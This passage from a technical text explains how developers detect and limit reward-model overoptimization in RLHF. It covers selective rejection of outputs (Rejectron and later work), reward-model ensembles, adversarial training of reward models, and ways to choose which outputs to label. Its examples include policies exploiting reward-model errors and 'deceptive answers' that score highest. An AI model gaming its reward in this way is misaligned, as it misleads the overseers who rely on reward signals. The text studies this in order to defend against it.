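| Iterated RLHF | 1,000 comparisons per round in Wolf and colleagues' study | None | Labels miss responses that the policy avoids |

The methods that need no new labels work best when the policy has moved only a short distance. Importance weighting has the clearest justification, but its drawbacks grow so quickly that Ackermann and colleagues had to remove nearly all of the weighting to use it on language models. Iterated RLHF needs more labels, but it is the only one of these methods that provides new evidence about the true reward.

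Importance weights can still help a developer decide when to collect that evidence. Calculating them took about ten minutes in a training run of nearly eleven hours, and the effective sample size shows how little information the old labels provide about the current policy. For long responses, it somewhat understates how useful the old labels are, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply into a large change in the probability of the whole text. A developer relying on it would probably collect new labels before the reward model had failed.

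## Withholding scores and choosing what to label

A developer can use a policy's unlabelled outputs to identify which ones the existing labels leave uncertain, even though the unlabelled outputs provide no evidence about whether they are good. The developer can then withhold scores from the uncertain outputs or send them to a judge, without guessing any labels.

### Rejecting what the labels don't settle

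*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies withholding predictions when an adversary chooses the test inputs. A learner first fits a classifier to labelled inputs. The adversary, who knows the classifier, the true labels and the learning algorithm, can then choose any test inputs. The learner sees these inputs without labels and decides which to reject, withholding its predictions for them. It should make few mistakes on the inputs it keeps and rarely reject fresh inputs from the training distribution.

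Like this adversary, a policy trained against a reward model produces inputs in response to a fitted model. The adversary's simplest tactic is to find one mistake and repeat it with tiny variations. A classifier that must answer every time has no defence against this, and neither does one that decides what to reject before seeing the test inputs.

For example, suppose that summaries are good exactly when their length falls within some unknown range. A judge has marked summaries of 20 and 70 words as bad, and summaries of 35 and 45 words as good. Every summary between 35 and 45 words must then be good, and every summary under 20 or over 70 words must be bad. The labels don't determine whether summaries between 20 and 35 words or between 45 and 70 words are good, so the learner withholds scores for those.

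The learner's task is harder if the judge has found no good summaries. Suppose the judge has marked summaries of 10, 20, 30, up to 100 words, all as bad. The good range must fit inside one of the gaps between these lengths, but the labels don't show which. The learner then sees 1,000 unlabelled outputs. Of these, 900 have between 60 and 70 words, and no other gap contains more than 20. If the learner withholds scores in the crowded gap and labels everything else bad, it makes at most 20 mistakes. Without the unlabelled outputs, it would have to withhold scores in every gap to be equally safe.

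A method based on the cluster assumption would give all 900 similar outputs the same label. Here, having so many similar outputs is a reason to withhold judgement, because a mistake about that gap would affect most of the outputs.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this reasoning to other kinds of rule:

1. Fit a classifier *h* to the *n* labelled inputs.
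2. Look for another classifier *c* that agrees with *h* on the labelled inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining unlabelled inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The developer can carry out the search in step 2 with ordinary training. They give each remaining unlabelled input the opposite of *h*'s label, include each labelled input *n* + 1 times with its known label, and fit a classifier to the mixture. Misclassifying even one labelled input then adds more training errors than disagreeing with *h* on all the unlabelled inputs could remove.

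If the labels are correct and the learner can represent the true rule, the algorithm can't stop while *h* is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs it has kept. The true rule would agree with *h* on all the labelled inputs and disagree with it on those mistakes, so the search would have found the true rule or another that disagrees with *h* even more. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

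Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, their adversary found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. They trained a second classifier to tell the original images from the test images, and rejected any image that looked clearly new. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. A leading method that chose its rejections without using the test images failed on the copies.

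### Error rates and noisy labels

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension *d*, the earlier measure of how flexible the available rules are. With *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled inputs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the adversary's inputs and the rejection rate on fresh inputs of the original kind are both at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

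The error rate counts only inputs that the learner keeps and gets wrong. With *d* = 10 and 10,000 labels, the limit on this rate is about 17% at 95% confidence. With a million labels, it falls to about 2%. Ignoring logarithms, the limit is of order √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of labels, whereas ordinary learning without a shift in the inputs achieves *d*/*n*.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For some classes of rules and some pairs of old and new distributions, the sum of the two rates is at least a constant times √(*d*/*n*), however many unlabelled inputs the learner has. In these cases, even millions of unlabelled outputs from a policy may not make up for a shortage of labels.

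Noisy labels can weaken the guarantee on errors and rejections, depending on the kind of noise. If even the best available rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and the disagreements can follow any pattern, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below √(η/8). When η is 2%, this limit is 5%. Rejectron's guarantee is also of order √η.

Random mistakes by the judge are easier to handle, because the learner can average them out with extra labels. However, the proven number of labels is about 16 billion, ignoring constants, for *d* = 10, *n* = 1,000, a 25% chance of a wrong label and 95% confidence.

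### Applying the guarantee to rewards

For a reward model, the classifier could predict which of two responses a judge prefers. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers disagreed with researchers on 23% of comparisons. If we treat all this disagreement as η, Rejectron's bound on the error rate exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The problem is less severe if most disagreements are random mistakes. The VC dimension of a large neural network also usually far exceeds the number of labels, which makes the bound useless even without noise.

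Rewards also vary by degree, but the theorem counts a slight misjudgement the same as a severe one. A bad response that scores five points too high would affect what a policy learns much more than one that scores slightly too high.

The guarantee covers only the outputs the learner saw before choosing what to reject. Once the policy trains on the resulting scores, it produces new outputs, and the old rejection rule may fail on them. With noiseless labels, the developer can rerun Rejectron on each new batch without collecting more labels, because the theorem covers any choice by the adversary. But each run may require fitting up to 1/ε classifiers, and the policy may then exploit any errors that remain.

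The learner may also have to reject a large share of the policy's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

$$\text{rejection rate on new inputs} \;\le\; \text{rejection rate on old inputs} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV(*P*, *Q*) is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the distance between the reference policy's outputs and the trained policy's is 0.52 at β = 1 and 0.84 at β = 0.5. The bound therefore allows the learner to reject more than four-fifths of the outputs at β = 0.5, although the policy's true reward has risen.

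A second bound suggests which outputs these would be. The share of the policy's outputs that the learner rejects and that training has made at most *k* times as likely is at most *k* times the old rejection rate. Under the optimal policy, the outputs with the highest learned reward rise in probability by the largest factor, so the bound limits their rejection least. These outputs include both the policy's real improvements and the reward model's worst errors.

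### Later work on arbitrary shifts

Later papers relax some of these limits. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed cost α for each rejection instead of limiting errors and rejections separately. Their method rejects inputs so as to minimise the worst loss under any rule that fits the labels. In classification with noiseless labels, the expected loss is at most

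$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

so the part that depends on the number of labels shrinks as quickly as in ordinary learning. They also cover linear regression, which is closer to reward learning. The labels there can be noisy numbers between −1 and 1, provided that their average is a linear function of the features. If rejecting costs as much as a squared error of 0.1 and the distance is 0.84, the shift adds at most 0.084 to the expected loss. Real reward models aren't linear in their inputs, and Kalai and Kanade know of no efficient version for more general regression.

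Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, avoid rejection by limiting how much the adversary can change each input. Their learner picks a rule that fits the labels and gives the same label to every original input that could have become the test input. With *d* = 10 and 10,000 labels, its error bound is about 1.5%, compared with 17% for Rejectron. But this requires some rule to make no mistakes even when the adversary can make changes twice as large. Allowing one-character changes to programs would violate that condition, because changing one character can turn a correct loop into a faulty one. A trained policy can also write new responses that aren't small changes to old ones.

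*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting with many rounds, where an adversary inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones and the learner finds out the true label after each round. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total mistakes and needless rejections over *T* rounds grow only in proportion to *d*² log *T*, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Developers can estimate that distribution well by sampling from the reference policy, but they can't afford a true label for every output. The method doesn't need labels for rejected inputs, but those are probably the ones a developer would most want to label. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrects part of the earlier paper's argument for the case where the distribution is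 unknown, and allows random label noise in the simple case of thresholds on a line.

Rejectron also requires a lot of computation, because finding the best-fitting classifier is hard even for simple kinds of rule. The shortcut from the handwriting experiment, which separates old inputs from new ones, doesn't always work. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example where the learner must reject all the new inputs but no available classifier can separate them from the old ones. Their algorithm first splits the inputs by predicted label, then looks for clearly new inputs within each part. For a reward model, this would mean comparing the policy's apparently good outputs with old outputs that also looked good.

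Rejecting every answer that a classifier can tell apart from earlier ones can reject too many. Singhal and colleagues found that answer lengths before and after training can overlap very little, so a classifier could recognise nearly every new answer by its length. Rejectron would reject those answers only if reward models that fit the labels disagreed about them.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms under the extra assumption that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. Another approach is to accept or reject a whole batch of inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) does this by using Rejectron's idea to test for harmful shifts. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning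 with Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about the distributions, judging whole batches is essentially as hard as judging single inputs. They also show that a learner can avoid this difficulty for linear classifiers if it can choose, before seeing the test set, which inputs to have labelled.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to policies that act over many steps. The learner has an expert's labelled demonstrations in one environment and unlabelled records of the situations the same expert reached in another. It keeps a small set of policies that fit the demonstrations, follows one of them, and stops as soon as another would act differently. The number of policies it needs doesn't depend on how many steps a task takes. However, the unlabelled records show situations reached by a competent expert, not outputs from a policy trained against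 a learned reward.

### Scoring a rejected output

A classifier can decline to answer, but when a reward model withholds a score, training still requires a default reward for each output the policy learns from. The choice of default affects what the policy learns. In the earlier example, deceptive answers had the highest learned reward, and at β = 0.5 they pulled the policy's average true reward down to −0.03.

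If the developer detects the deceptive answers and scores them 0, the same as ordinary answers, the average true reward rises to 0.45 instead. If the rejection rule also removes the good answers, every answer scores 0 and the average stays at the reference policy's 0.10, so rejecting too many answers is safe in this example but wastes the training. If the default score for rejected answers were well below 0, the policy would also learn to avoid new kinds of good answer.

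Giving no reward in doubtful states worked well for Xu and Denil's robots, but a human label is better than any default reward when the developer can afford one, because a person can tell an improvement from an error.

### Penalising disagreement

Training several reward models provides a more gradual penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of *k* models: their mean, their minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

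$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2, \qquad \bar r = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat r_i .$$

Suppose four models give a padded summary a score of 4 and a fifth gives it −1. The mean is still high, at 3, and the minimum is −1. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, they saw no over-optimisation with the minimum or the penalised score, even with 25% of the labels flipped, but they did see it with the mean when labels were flipped. All three methods improved on a single model's average result, by about 30% with clean labels and by more than twice that with flipped labels.

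In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised score reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty of 0.01. A single model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the true reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pre-training runs, but that policies still exploited errors all the members shared. If five models all give a deceptive answer a score of 3, the mean, the minimum and the mean with a penalty for disagreement are all 3.

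Strong optimisation can make rare shared errors common. Suppose each of five models independently overrates a tenth of the reference policy's outputs. All five then overrate about one output in 100,000. If those outputs score five points above everything else, they make up about 18% of the optimal policy's outputs at β = 0.5. Models trained on the same labels are unlikely to err independently, so the share of the reference policy's outputs that all five overrate would probably be higher.

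Unlike an ordinary ensemble, Rejectron searches for disagreement. If all the good summaries in the labelled data are long, five reward models trained with different seeds may all learn to value length. Rejectron would look for a model that fits the same labels but scores the policy's long summaries differently. This search could reveal a shared error that random seeds miss, provided that the labels are consistent with more than one explanation.

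Ensembles also take more memory and computation, and later research has tried to reduce both. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other methods that give one shared network several scoring heads, or average the parameters of separately trained models. It also describes newer designs that send each input to specialised parts of a model, though these generally make scoring slower. Sharing more of the network reduces the memory and computation an ensemble needs, but could also lead its members to make more of the same errors.

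### Training on adversarial outputs

Instead of waiting for a policy to find the reward model's errors, developers can look for them deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, present a method called Adv-RM:

1. Train an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above the reference policy's average and a second reward model scores very low.
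2. Keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of them with an above-average response from the reference policy, and label the adversarial response as the worse one.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat.

When a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward, the attack succeeded on every held-out prompt. By a looser standard of success, only 8% of outputs succeeded from an ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps. Against three leading reward models, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of the high-scoring responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

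After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models before they began to exploit the reward.

This method does guess labels, but its guesses contradict the reward model's current score, whereas the pseudo-labels in ordinary self-training usually repeat it. Each guess relies on the second model's low score and on the assumption that very unusual responses are bad. It will be wrong when an unusual response deserves the high score the target model gave it, and the method can't detect errors that both models share.

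Bukharin and colleagues also found that the correlation between their disagreement measure and the true reward was only −0.05 for ordinary responses from the reference policy, but −0.70 for adversarial responses. Penalising every small disagreement may therefore mostly add noise to the rewards, while a very large disagreement is a useful sign that the true reward is low.

### Choosing which outputs to label

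With a limited budget, a developer could label random outputs from the current policy, the highest-scoring ones, or those on which reward models disagree, and would find different errors with each choice.

High-scoring outputs are the best place to look for overrated answers, especially early in training. At β = 1 in the earlier example, deceptive answers make up 1.7% of the policy's outputs, so a random sample of ten has only a 16% chance of including one. If the judge instead labels the ten highest-scoring answers out of 1,000, they are probably all deceptive. By β = 0.5 the advantage is smaller, because a random sample of ten would probably include a deceptive answer anyway.

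However, this rule can't find good answers that the reward model underrates. Disagreement between models might reveal them, but only if they are among the candidates. A trained policy may almost never write such answers, so it makes sense to include some outputs from the reference policy too.

Labelling outputs that reward models disagree about also narrows down the possible models. If two classifiers fit all the existing labels but disagree about an output, a correct label for that output rules out one of them. This doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. Even when they disagree, the gain isn't certain. Christiano and colleagues' crude disagreement rule did worse than random selection on some tasks.

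An output's position can matter as much as its score. In the earlier example of label propagation, eight chains of unlabelled summaries raised the value of a bad summary, E, to 0.68. Labelling E as 0 corrects its value and sets the three summaries in each chain to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the developer instead labels the middle summary of one chain as 0, E's value falls only to 0.55, and the method still classifies E as good.

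Two of the rules would select E. It has a high score because the old reward model overrates it, and its predicted value changes greatly when the developer adds the policy's outputs to the graph. More generally, a developer could train one reward model with the policy-shaped data and one without, then ask people to judge the outputs whose scores differ most.

A mistaken label on such an influential output does more harm than usual. If the judge wrongly labels E as 1, every summary in the chains also gets a value of 1. If three people label E instead, each is right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time.

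### Random labels for measurement

Labels on outputs chosen for training give a biased estimate of the policy's average true reward. In the example at β = 1, the ten highest-scoring answers would probably have an average true reward of −2, while the policy's average is 0.19. To measure the policy's average, the developer needs to label randomly chosen outputs, or at least know the probability of choosing each output.

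For example, a judge could label the 50 highest-scoring outputs out of 1,000 and a random 50 of the other 950. If each random label counts 19 times, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average label for all 1,000. The judge can find overrated outputs among the top 50, and the random 50 keep the estimate from depending only on outputs the reward model scores highly.

The developer should keep some labels for randomly chosen outputs out of the reward model's training data and use them to check its accuracy, because a model usually does better on examples it has trained on. With 400 such labels, the margin of error for the share of good outputs is about five percentage points. That estimate applies only to the policy that produced the outputs, so the developer needs to replace the labels as the policy changes.
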